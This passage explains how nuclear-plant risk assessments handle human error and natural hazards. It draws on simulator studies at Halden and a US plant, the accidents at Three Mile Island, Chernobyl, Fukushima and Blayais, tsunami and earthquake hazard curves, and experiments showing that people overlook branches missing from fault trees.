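Researchers can test these probabilities by putting real crews through simulated accidents. The largest such test took place at Halden in Norway, in a full-scale simulator of a pressurised water reactor, and NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* summarises the results. Thirteen teams of analysts, nearly all using different methods, predicted how likely fourteen licensed crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who judged their performance had not seen the predictions.

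There were two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In one, a tube broke in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In the other, the steam generators lost that separate supply. A crew then has to start "bleed and feed", letting hot water and steam out of the reactor while pumping cold water in.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
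| Broken tube: notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking | 7 of 7 |
| Broken tube: find and isolate it, with no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Broken tube: find and isolate it, with normal readings | 1 of 14 |
| Broken tube: lower the reactor's pressure, hard version | 2 of 14 |
| Broken tube: lower the reactor's pressure, easy version | 1 of 14 |
| Lost water supply: start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry, with two faulty gauges | 7 of 10 |
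| Same task with working gauges | 0 of 10 |
| Lost water supply: start bleed and feed late, but before core damage | 0 of 7 |

Many analysts underestimated how likely crews were to fail the hardest tasks. Seven of ten crews failed bleed and feed with faulty gauges. Most predictions of the failure probability were above 0.1, but that is still low. If the true probability had been 0.1, the chance of seven or more failures would have been about 1 in 110,000.

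The predictions also differed from each other. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, they typically spanned a factor of about 100 for the broken tube and 10 or slightly more for the lost water supply. No method was consistently high or low, but regulators often assume that certain methods always err on the side of caution, and use them to screen out minor risks.

As a group, the analysts ranked the four hardest broken-tube tasks correctly. Individual teams often got the order wrong, and some teams' failure probabilities for very easy and very hard tasks differed by less than a factor of ten.

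The predicted failure rates were low partly because analysts expected the emergency procedures to lead most crews to the right action. In the faulty-gauge scenario, the procedure required crews to start bleed and feed when two of three water levels fell below 12 percent. Two gauges had stuck above that value, so the condition could never be met. Most crews were also busy following an instruction to restore the water supply, which the scenario had made impossible. Two of the three successful crews started in time only because an unexpected rise in the reactor's pressure triggered a different instruction. The third had slowed the loss of water by reducing the pressure gradually.

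The failure rates do not apply directly to real plants, because the researchers made some scenarios deliberately hard and set strict time limits, and the crews were one operator short. But the analysts had detailed descriptions of the same scenarios, so these conditions do not explain their low predictions.

The study could hardly test the predictions for the easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the NRC calculates a 90 percent range for the error probability of about 0.01 percent to 13 percent. Confirming a rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without an error.

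### Teams using the same method

The Halden study could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst, because only one method was used by more than one team. A second study, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), used an American plant's training simulator and had at least two teams apply each of its four main methods. The nine teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers, as analysts normally do.

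*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a study with only four crews. All four failed a task after the reactor's main pumps lost their cooling water, and three failed another task in a scenario that combined a lost water supply with a broken tube. None failed the remaining two tasks, one of which only three crews attempted.

For most tasks, teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Most teams ranked the tasks roughly correctly, but many underestimated the difficulty of the one that every crew failed. All the teams agreed on which task was easiest but gave it very different probabilities.

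Liao and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to choices the methods leave open, such as how long each step takes and whether the crew will notice and correct a mistake. Studying the task in more detail usually improved a team's understanding of what could go wrong, but not always its estimate of the error probability. An analysis can therefore be useful for rewriting a procedure even if its probability estimate is poor.

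The results were somewhat more consistent than those from Halden, perhaps because some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results. The plant visits may also have helped.

### Actions that nobody had modelled

Analysts in both studies received a list of tasks to consider. In a real PRA, analysts have to make that list themselves. They can find errors of omission, such as skipping a step, by going through the procedures. Errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong or unnecessary action, are much harder to list. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues wrote in *INTENT* (1992) that PRAs ordinarily left out errors that result from wrong decisions, because such errors are hard to think of and analysts had no method for estimating their probabilities.

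The operators at Three Mile Island made an error of this kind. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened and stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Emergency pumps then automatically sent water into the reactor.

The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so within about five minutes of the start of the accident they turned off one emergency pump and greatly reduced the flow from the rest. Water kept escaping for more than two hours before someone closed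 a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

At Three Mile Island the emergency cooling pumps worked, but the operators turned them down, for reasons that made sense given their instruments and training. A fault tree for emergency cooling would have included pumps that failed to start, but Benjamin and colleagues note that WASH-1400's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not account for inadequate control room instruments.

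At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. The electricity grid's controller then delayed the test into the night. When the reactor's power fell almost to zero, the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, but reached 200 megawatts instead of the 700 or more in the plan. They blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, then went ahead with the test anyway.

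When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods' graphite sections at first increased the power in the lower part of the core, and the reactor exploded. In 1992, an international advisory group put more of the blame on the reactor's design than it had in its first report. To predict the accident, an analyst would have needed to foresee both the operators' decisions and the design fault that made those decisions so dangerous.

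Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima came from a risk that PRAs already covered. On that basis, they calculate a rate of one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000. But one accident is little evidence, and almost any PRA will look accurate if the count leaves out the accidents it missed.

Crews made smaller errors of commission at Halden. While cooling the reactor, four of the fourteen crews accidentally triggered a protection system that closed the steam lines. They had released steam at the maximum rate, as the procedure required, but had not allowed for a large pressure difference. Three of the four did not immediately realise what had happened.

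### Putting management into the numbers

Lessons from a similar event at Davis-Besse in 1977 could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so when the accident happened in March 1979. Shuttle managers similarly discounted their engineers' warnings, and managers at the chemical plants Taylor studied put off acting on recommendations that could have prevented accidents.

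Managers can also weaken several safeguards at once. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The company had shut down the refrigeration that should have kept the chemical cold, workers had disconnected the flare that should have burned escaping gas, and the scrubber that should have neutralised it was on standby. Multiplying the usual failure rates of these systems would have given a very low probability that all three would be unavailable, because it would have ignored cost-cutting and poor maintenance as a common cause of failure.

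Some analysts have tried to account for management quality by adjusting failure rates. Williams and Hurst, in *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*, tested a method called MANAGER at two British sites that stored chlorine. Assessors asked about 12 areas, including maintenance, training and accident reporting, and turned the answers into a multiplier for standard failure rates. The multiplier is 1 for an average site, 0.1 for a completely good one and 100 for a completely bad one. Across about 50 audits, the multipliers ranged from 0.5 to 8.

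The two sites scored 0.9 and 1.7, so the method predicted about twice as much risk at the second. The companies then supplied their injury records. Williams and Hurst say that one company's safety record was about twice as good as the other's, but their table shows injury rates only about 1.4 times as high at the worse company. The method ranked the two companies correctly, but there was a 50 percent chance of that happening by luck. Injury rates are also a poor test, because they mostly reflect ordinary workplace accidents rather than large chlorine leaks.

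Such a multiplier has a larger effect where safety depends on backups. If poor management raised every equipment failure probability in the invented plant by a factor of 1.7, the core damage frequency would rise by a factor of 4.7, because both generators, the switchboard and the steam pump would become less reliable. A regulator who knew only that the plant's equipment was "somewhat worse than average" could easily miss this increase.

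### Whether human action makes PRAs too optimistic

Accident reports are a biased sample, since a crew that prevents an accident usually gets much less attention than one that fails to. The usual argument that PRAs are too optimistic nevertheless starts with these reports, most of which involve human error. The Energy Institute, a professional body, says in *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026) that human error plays a role in more than half of major incidents.

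Crews often do things that a PRA would give them little or no credit for. At Browns Ferry, operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. In 2011 the tsunami also disabled most of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of the plant that melted down. Workers there laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day, and none of its four reactors suffered core damage.

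The Halden study measured one such recovery. Seven crews failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used dependence formulas like those in THERP and were too pessimistic. At high dependence, for example, the chance of a second failure is at least 0.5, so the chance that all seven crews would recover is less than 1 in 100. By the time the crews had a second chance, the gauges made the problem easier to see. The formulas account for whether the same people are using the same procedure, but not for what the crew has learned in the meantime.

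Underestimating one failure probability can cancel out overestimating another. Suppose an analyst estimates a 0.1 chance that operators fail at a hard task and a 0.5 chance that they then fail to recover, when the true values are 0.7 and 0.07. The calculated chance of both failures is 0.05, and the true chance is 0.049. The combined estimate is almost right, but the plant's owner might spend money on improving the recovery when the first task needed attention.

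For the tasks that analysts include, the evidence does not show a consistent error in one direction. The better argument that assessments are too optimistic concerns the operator actions they leave out. Omitting errors of commission makes the calculated risk too low, while omitting rescues makes it too high. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl suggest that the missing errors have mattered more, but two accidents are too few to show by how much, and operators' training, instruments and procedures have improved greatly since then.

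### Current methods and recent tests

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, is meant to address some of the weaknesses that the simulator studies exposed. It divides a task into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action, and coordination between teams. The analyst chooses the ways each function could fail and the conditions that would make failure more likely. The method includes a separate probability that the crew will run out of time.

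It mostly combines multipliers by adding the amount by which each exceeds 1, instead of multiplying them together. If one condition makes an error 3 times as likely and another makes it 5 times as likely, the combined factor is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, whereas SPAR-H would give 15. Several bad conditions are therefore less likely to produce an absurdly high probability, but data are needed to determine which rule is more accurate.

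NRC staff have used the method to recalculate the probabilities of some of the most important human errors in the agency's plant models. They also calculated the effect on core damage frequency and recommended improvements to the method (Smith 2025, *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*). The recalculation shows how much the choice of method changes a PRA, but not which result is closer to what crews would do. In July 2025 the agency released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*, which covers the database behind the method.

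That database comes mainly from simulators of conventional reactors, so it may be of little use for new designs with much more automation. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) estimated how much this matters in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, using a simplified model and 21 invented data entries arranged like the real ones. In their three examples, the top of the 90 percent range for an error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the bottom. Where a condition had fewer than three entries, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. These ranges are much narrower than the disagreements between teams at Halden, partly because they assume that the model is right and that every analyst would rate the conditions the same way.

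The Electric Power Research Institute, which the US power industry funds, released a new method for analyzing dependence in 2025 (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*). Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026, *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*) still call dependence a critical source of uncertainty, especially when operators must carry out several tasks in order during a long loss of power.

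Other researchers are trying to test or replace the analysts' judgement. *Uncertainty-Based Validation Methodology and Experimental Analysis* (Albati, Sakurahara and colleagues, 2025) combines simulations with experiments on how people perform outside the control room during a fire, a task the Halden crews were never given. *TEAM-SimHRA for Team-Level HRA* (Xiao, 2026) proposes using AI agents to play the members of a control room crew. A simulated crew could repeat a scenario thousands of times, enough to count even rare errors, but the counts would be useful only if the agents made the same mistakes as real operators. Xiao writes that no earlier system of this kind had produced human error figures that matched past events in a rigorous comparison.

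## Earthquakes, tsunamis and floods as inputs

A PRA has to include the frequency of waves high enough to flood the reactor. Unlike operator mistakes, which happen often enough for researchers to count in a simulator, such a wave may never have reached the site in recorded history. Written history covers a thousand years or so at best. According to IAEA training slides, natural hazards often dominate a plant's risk, and analysts cannot rule out severe earthquakes anywhere over the periods that matter, which run up to 10 million years.

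### The hazard curve and the fragility curve

The hazard curve gives the frequency of events worse than each severity, such as waves higher than 8 metres. The fragility curve gives the probability that the plant fails at each severity. If H(s) is the hazard curve and F(s) the fragility curve, the frequency of core damage is:

∫ F(s) × (−dH/ds) ds

An analyst can divide the hazard into bands, multiply the frequency of each band by the chance of failure in that band, and add up the results. Suppose the invented plant stands on a coast, with its buildings 10 metres above the sea. The analyst estimates that waves exceed 8 metres once in 100,000 years, 10 metres once in a million years and 12 metres once in 10 million years. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for waves that are actually 25 percent higher than estimated at every frequency.

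| Wave height | Chance of core damage | Frequency per year | Core damage per year | Frequency if waves are 25% higher | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 m | 0.01 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 to 12 m | 0.5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Over 12 m | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

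A 25 percent error in tsunami height makes the calculated tsunami risk ten times too low. With the original curve, tsunamis add 6 percent to the 10⁻⁵ that the analyst calculated for losses of outside power, compared with 63 percent with the corrected curve.

Fragility curves for earthquakes usually rise more gently than those for floods. A common formula for the probability of failure at peak acceleration a is F(a) = Φ(ln(a/m)/β), where m is the acceleration at which the equipment has an even chance of failing, β sets the spread and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If m is 0.9 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and β is 0.4, the chance of failure is 50 percent at 0.9 g and 4 percent at 0.45 g. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* contrasts this gradual rise with the "cliff edge" in flooding, where water slightly above the expected level can have severe consequences.

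### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, revised its tsunami estimate several times.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height above the local reference level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method, using known earthquakes | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on the site |
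| 2008 | Model of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, 14 to 15 m on the site |

The original estimate of flooding at Fukushima was 3.122 metres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, point out that nobody can estimate flooding to the nearest millimetre even today. TEPCO cut the site down from a bluff about 30 metres high to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater.

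The 2002 method came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Analysts took the largest known earthquake in each zone and varied details such as its position and angle. Epstein (2011), in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*, quotes the society's finding that the design tsunami heights averaged twice the historical ones. But doubling the historical heights gives no protection where the record is missing an event. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, none with an earthquake in the part of the trench directly off the plant, where no large one had been recorded. It then raised pump motors and sealed openings in buildings.

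Five months after the society published its method, a government earthquake panel concluded that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. According to 失敗学会, a Japanese association for the study of failures, the panel put the chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake at 20 percent in 30 years. For any one stretch of the trench, it put the chance at about 6 percent over the same period, or roughly one earthquake every 500 years. The panel rated its confidence in these estimates as low.

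TEPCO's engineers were also working on hazard curves. Annaka, Satake and colleagues noted in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach* that analysts commonly drew such curves for earthquakes but rarely for tsunamis. In a logic tree, the analyst weights each competing assumption and calculates a hazard curve for every combination. Reuters reported in March 2011 that TEPCO's researchers had found, on their most cautious assumptions, a roughly 10 percent chance that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years, or about 1 in 475 per year. A wave just above the design height would have threatened the pumps at the shore, though not the main buildings.

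In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the panel's earthquake could produce a tsunami of nearly 16 metres at the plant. Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011) reports that the company did not make this result public until August 2011. If every such earthquake produced a wave that high, the panel's 6 percent would mean a flood over the site about once in 500 years. Not every one would, but even if only one in ten put water above 10 metres, the site would flood once in 5,000 years, twice as often as the US objective allows for core damage from all causes.

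### The tsunami of 869

The other 2008 calculation concerned the Jōgan tsunami, which struck the coast north of the plant in 869. A 1974 Soviet catalogue had already listed the earthquake that caused it at magnitude 8.6. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the company told the government in 1994 that the Jōgan tsunami was probably no larger than one in 1611. Geologists later found sand that the Jōgan and earlier tsunamis had carried far inland. Epstein cites three of their studies, which imply that a large tsunami strikes the Sendai region every 800 to 1,100 years. At that rate, the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life is 4 or 5 percent.

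The modelled wave of 9.2 metres would not have reached buildings at 10 metres, so an analyst who took the Jōgan evidence at face value would have predicted that the plant would lose its seawater pumps, but not that the whole site would flood. However, the margin was only 0.8 metres, and a tsunami's height can vary by far more than that over a short distance. In 2011 the tsunami was about 13 metres high at Fukushima Daiichi and 9 metres at Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres away. TEPCO found that wave peaks from two parts of the fault had coincided more strongly at Daiichi.

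TEPCO treated both 2008 results as trial calculations. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* states that the company asked the civil engineers' society to consider the two earthquakes, and searched for tsunami sand in 2009 and 2010. It found none in the south of the prefecture, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that it found some north of the plant, up to 4 metres above the reference level. A lack of sand at the plant would have been weak evidence against past tsunamis, because a high cliff had stood there until TEPCO removed it. TEPCO briefed the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

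People still disagree about whether the company should have acted sooner. A Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay damages in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2025, holding that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. A PRA analyst can include a doubtful scenario with a low weight without deciding whether it is true, whereas a court has to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to require action.

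### What the PRA left out

The PRA that TEPCO used to plan for severe accidents covered faults that start inside the plant but not tsunamis, so the plant's core damage frequency was in effect calculated as if tsunamis never occurred. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), the conference paper in which TEPCO presented its trial hazard curves, describes methods for estimating fragility and analysing the plant's systems as still under development. Epstein writes that TEPCO had repeatedly put off a flood PRA as too expensive and of low priority.

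Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, estimated how much the choice of earthquakes affects the calculated tsunami hazard. They drew two hazard curves for a point off the Fukushima coast where the sea is 150 metres deep, both for the day before the disaster. One curve comes from an old model that includes only earthquakes of the sizes that experts then expected, and the other from a new model in which several sections of the trench can rupture together.

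| Frequency of a higher wave | Height with the old model | Height with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | 5 m | 25 m |

At that point the 2011 tsunami was 6.9 metres high. Sugino and colleagues put the frequency of a higher wave at less than 1 in a million per year with the old model and about 1 in 1,000 with the new one. Interpolating between the heights in the table gives about 1 in 2,500 for the new model, which is still hundreds of times the old figure. The wave heights on the two curves differ by only a factor of two for the most common of these waves, and by a factor of five for the rarer ones.

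The new model benefits from hindsight because it is based partly on the 2011 earthquake, but an analyst could have found the problem with less knowledge. Giving the new model a weight of only 10 percent in 2010 would have produced an average frequency of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the old model's upper limit. Sugino and colleagues also fitted the usual relation between the size and frequency of earthquakes to moderate ones recorded from 1980 to February 2011. When extended to magnitude 9, the relation nearly matched the official estimate of how often an earthquake like that of 2011 occurs, so the error came from capping the size at the largest earthquake on record.

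A wave of about 13 metres hit the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake. The plant's owner had considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611 when it chose a ground level of 14.8 metres, though it did not know their heights at the site. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, so the wave came within a metre of ground level. Onagawa's planners had no hazard curve but made a better decision than TEPCO's, and they also had some luck.

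### Shaking beyond the design value

The shaking at all of Japan's nuclear plants is a fairer test than Fukushima alone, which people study because it flooded. In a 2014 ruling, a court in Fukui counted five times in under ten years that an earthquake had exceeded the shaking assumed in a plant's design: at Onagawa in 2005 and 2011, Shika and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

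Japan had 17 commercial nuclear sites, with roughly 500 site-years of operation by 2011. If each design value had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded per year, the expected number of exceedances was 0.05. Although two of the five that occurred came from the same earthquake, the chance of even four independent exceedances would have been about 1 in 4 million.

Owners had not claimed that frequency. Under the older Japanese rules, they derived the design value from past earthquakes and known faults, including any that had moved in the last 50,000 years, and attached no probability to it. In some cases, the shaking exceeded the design value only at certain vibration frequencies. The test therefore refutes the belief that these values were close to the worst possible shaking, but it does not show whether any particular PRA was accurate.

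The plants withstood the shaking much better than the tsunami. At some of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors, the shaking was more than twice the design value, but Epstein reports no major damage to safety systems. At Fukushima Daiichi, the strongest horizontal shaking was about 26 percent above the design value. TEPCO found no earthquake damage to safety systems there either, although flooding and explosions made this hard to check. Safety margins in the buildings and equipment had made up for underestimating the hazard. In a PRA, the errors from a hazard curve that is too low and a fragility curve that is too high could cancel out in the same way.

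### Why hazard maps are hard to score

Governments also publish earthquake hazard maps, which in principle cover enough places to be tested. Epstein reproduces official probabilities, from January 2011, of very strong shaking at each Japanese nuclear site within 30 years. The probability was 84 percent for Hamaoka and 0.0 percent for six other sites, including Fukushima Daiichi. Epstein estimates that shaking at Daiichi reached that level ten weeks later. If 0.0 percent meant less than 0.05 percent, the chance of such shaking at one or more of the six sites over the 30 years was at most 0.3 percent. Hamaoka has had no such shaking since the probabilities were issued. Assuming a constant rate, there was about a 38 percent chance of this even if the 84 percent was correct, so it is little evidence against that figure.

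The seismologist Robert Geller wrote in *Nature* in April 2011 that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 with ten or more deaths had struck a place where the official hazard map showed a relatively low probability. He concluded that Japan should discard the map. The pattern suggests the map may be wrong, but a correct map could produce the same pattern because low-risk areas cover most of the country. If three small zones each had a 2 percent chance per year of a deadly earthquake and the rest of Japan together had a 20 percent chance, most deadly earthquakes would strike outside the zones even if the map were perfect.

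Seth Stein, Geller and Mian Liu extended the criticism in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012). They cited the earthquakes in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011, among others, all in places that maps had shown as relatively safe. They urged mapmakers to state their uncertainties and test their maps against simpler ones. Thomas Hanks and colleagues (2012) and Arthur Frankel (2013) defended the maps. Shaking is expected to exceed the level shown on a probabilistic map at a certain proportion of places, so a few such cases do not prove the map wrong.

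Both sides of the dispute over earthquake hazard maps have a point, but they could not settle it quickly because there are too few independent tests. A typical map shows the level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years. One earthquake shakes many towns, so a country has far fewer independent tests than towns. Suppose it has 20 independent regions. If the map is right, the expected number of exceedances in ten years is 0.42, and the chance of none is 66 percent. If the true frequency is twice as high, the chance of none is still 43 percent. Choosing three disasters from around the world does not help, because nobody has counted the regions where nothing happened.

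Edward Brooks, Stein and Bruce Spencer (2016) compared Japan's earthquake hazard maps with a longer record, 510 years of reconstructed shaking. They also tested a map with the same hazard everywhere and versions of the real maps with the hazard values shuffled among places. The uniform and shuffled maps better predicted the share of places where shaking exceeded the mapped value, but the real maps were closer to the strongest shaking at each place. The real maps were therefore useful for telling dangerous places from safer ones but poorly calibrated overall. The comparison did not test forecasts, because the mapmakers already knew much of the history.

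### The flood at Blayais

Flooding had nearly caused a serious accident in France eleven years before Fukushima. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water up the Gironde estuary and over the dykes around the four reactors at Blayais, near Bordeaux. Water ran through underground passages into the buildings of reactors 1 and 2. It disabled pumps for emergency core cooling and containment spray. It also disabled one of the two sets of pumps that supplied reactor 1 with essential cooling water. The storm cut some of the power lines to the plant as well. The remaining equipment kept the reactors cool, and the French authorities rated the event's severity at 2, the same as Forsmark's.

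The designers had combined a very high tide with a storm surge but had not added wind-driven waves. The owner, Électricité de France, had already decided to raise the dykes but had postponed the work. The PRAs published for French reactors in 1990 did not cover external flooding.

An analyst who included floods would still have underestimated the risk by treating the flood and the power failure as independent. Suppose a site floods once in 1,000 years and loses outside power for a day once in 20 years. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on the same day about once in 7 million years. If half of the storms that flood the site also cut its power, they coincide once in 2,000 years. A failure of the dam above Oconee would also link flooding to power loss.

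### Hazard estimates since 2011

Most reassessments since Fukushima have raised the estimated hazard. In 2012 a Japanese government panel put the highest possible wave from the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, at 34 metres, up from less than 20 metres in a 2003 forecast. At the Ohi plant, the peak acceleration for the design earthquake rose from 405 to 856 gal (a gal is about a thousandth of a g). These worst-case figures have no frequencies attached, so they cannot be used directly in a PRA.

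Hazard curves have also become more common, but they can still omit the rarest, largest events. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Outline of "Probabilistic Hazard Assessment of Tsunami due to Large Earthquakes"* (2020) presents probabilities of tsunamis from the Nankai Trough but excludes the very largest earthquakes there, whose frequency is poorly known. That may be reasonable for planning a town's sea wall, but a reactor PRA has to include those earthquakes.

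In the United States, the NRC ordered every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards. Bloomberg reviewed the resulting correspondence in 2019 and found that 54 of 60 plants faced a possible flood beyond what their designers had allowed for, most often from intense local rain. Many owners responded with temporary barriers and portable pumps. The flood estimates came mainly from worst-case calculations, so the share of plants with a higher flood hazard cannot be used to calculate a change in core damage frequency.

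Japanese reactor owners must now submit PRAs every five years. Narukawa and colleagues report that the restarted pressurised water reactors have PRAs for earthquakes and tsunamis as well as internal faults, with core damage frequencies generally between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Higher sea walls and extra equipment can keep these frequencies low even if the hazard has risen. But a low total is reliable only if the tail of the hazard curve is right, and the 15 years of operation since 2011 are too short a period to test that.

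The hazard estimate also depends on the honesty of whoever produces it. In January 2026 Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, disclosed that it might have improperly selected the earthquake simulations used to set the level of shaking the plant must be designed to withstand. It had told the regulator that it ran 20 simulations for each case and used the one closest to the average. But its staff had produced many sets of 20 and picked among them. The regulator suspended its review of the plant.

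## Missing scenarios and ranges that are too narrow

Analysts can use more data to correct a pump's failure rate or a hazard curve, but not to find an accident that nobody has thought of, because they don't know what to measure. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. Fischhoff's *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, gives this as an example of failing to see how a system works as a whole. Analysts also have to use judgement where they lack data, and people tend to be too sure of their judgements.

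### A fault tree with branches missing

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. They describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

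Two more groups of students saw the same tree with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the remaining branches probably didn't cover everything. If the students had allowed for the missing causes, their figure for "other" would have risen enough to cover those causes. The researchers then repeated part of the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

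| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The two groups of students moved only 16 and 28 percent of the missing share into "other." The mechanics moved 41 percent, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in calling them almost as insensitive to what was missing as lay people. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less likely.

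The experiment's "right" answers come from people who saw the full tree, not from counts of real starting failures, so it tests whether people are consistent rather than accurate. It also can't show how much a real PRA leaves out, because the researchers chose what to remove. An analyst who knew how often the listed causes occurred and used the first group's 14 percent for the "other" branch would underestimate the total by a factor of 1.6. A PRA normally has no "other" branch, which amounts to giving it zero and raises the factor to 1.9. The error is much larger when the missing scenario dominates the risk, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

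For comparison, Taylor's chemical plant PRAs failed to predict five or six of 26 major accidents.

Researchers found the same bias in later experiments and tried to explain it. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, may count them under a remaining branch, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results suggested that the first was the main reason and that the second contributed.

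*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation, which is that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. The starting point is 14 percent per branch with seven branches and 25 percent with four. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. If this explanation is right, an analyst can raise the estimate for a danger just by splitting it into several branches.

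The evidence for that pull towards equal shares has held up fairly well. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication, with 603 Americans, of a related 2003 experiment. Most of the eleven effects reappeared, but seven were smaller than in the original and two were indistinguishable from zero.

Asking people to list more causes before they estimate the missing share can lower their estimate instead of raising it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to list more causes gave "other" a lower share than people who had to list fewer. They found the longer list hard to fill and apparently concluded from this that few causes were left. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they had recalled than on how easily they recalled them. They were also less biased by a shortened tree,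 though they still adjusted too little. A review team should therefore include people who know the plant, and it shouldn't treat running out of ideas as evidence that the list is complete.

### How often experts' ranges miss

In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. According to Slovic and colleagues, none of the seven ranges contained it.

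This famous test is weak evidence by itself because the engineers were all predicting the same embankment, and something unexpected in the clay could have made them all wrong. The chance of seven misses was 1 in 128 if their errors were independent, but it would have been close to 1 in 2 if their ranges had been nearly identical.

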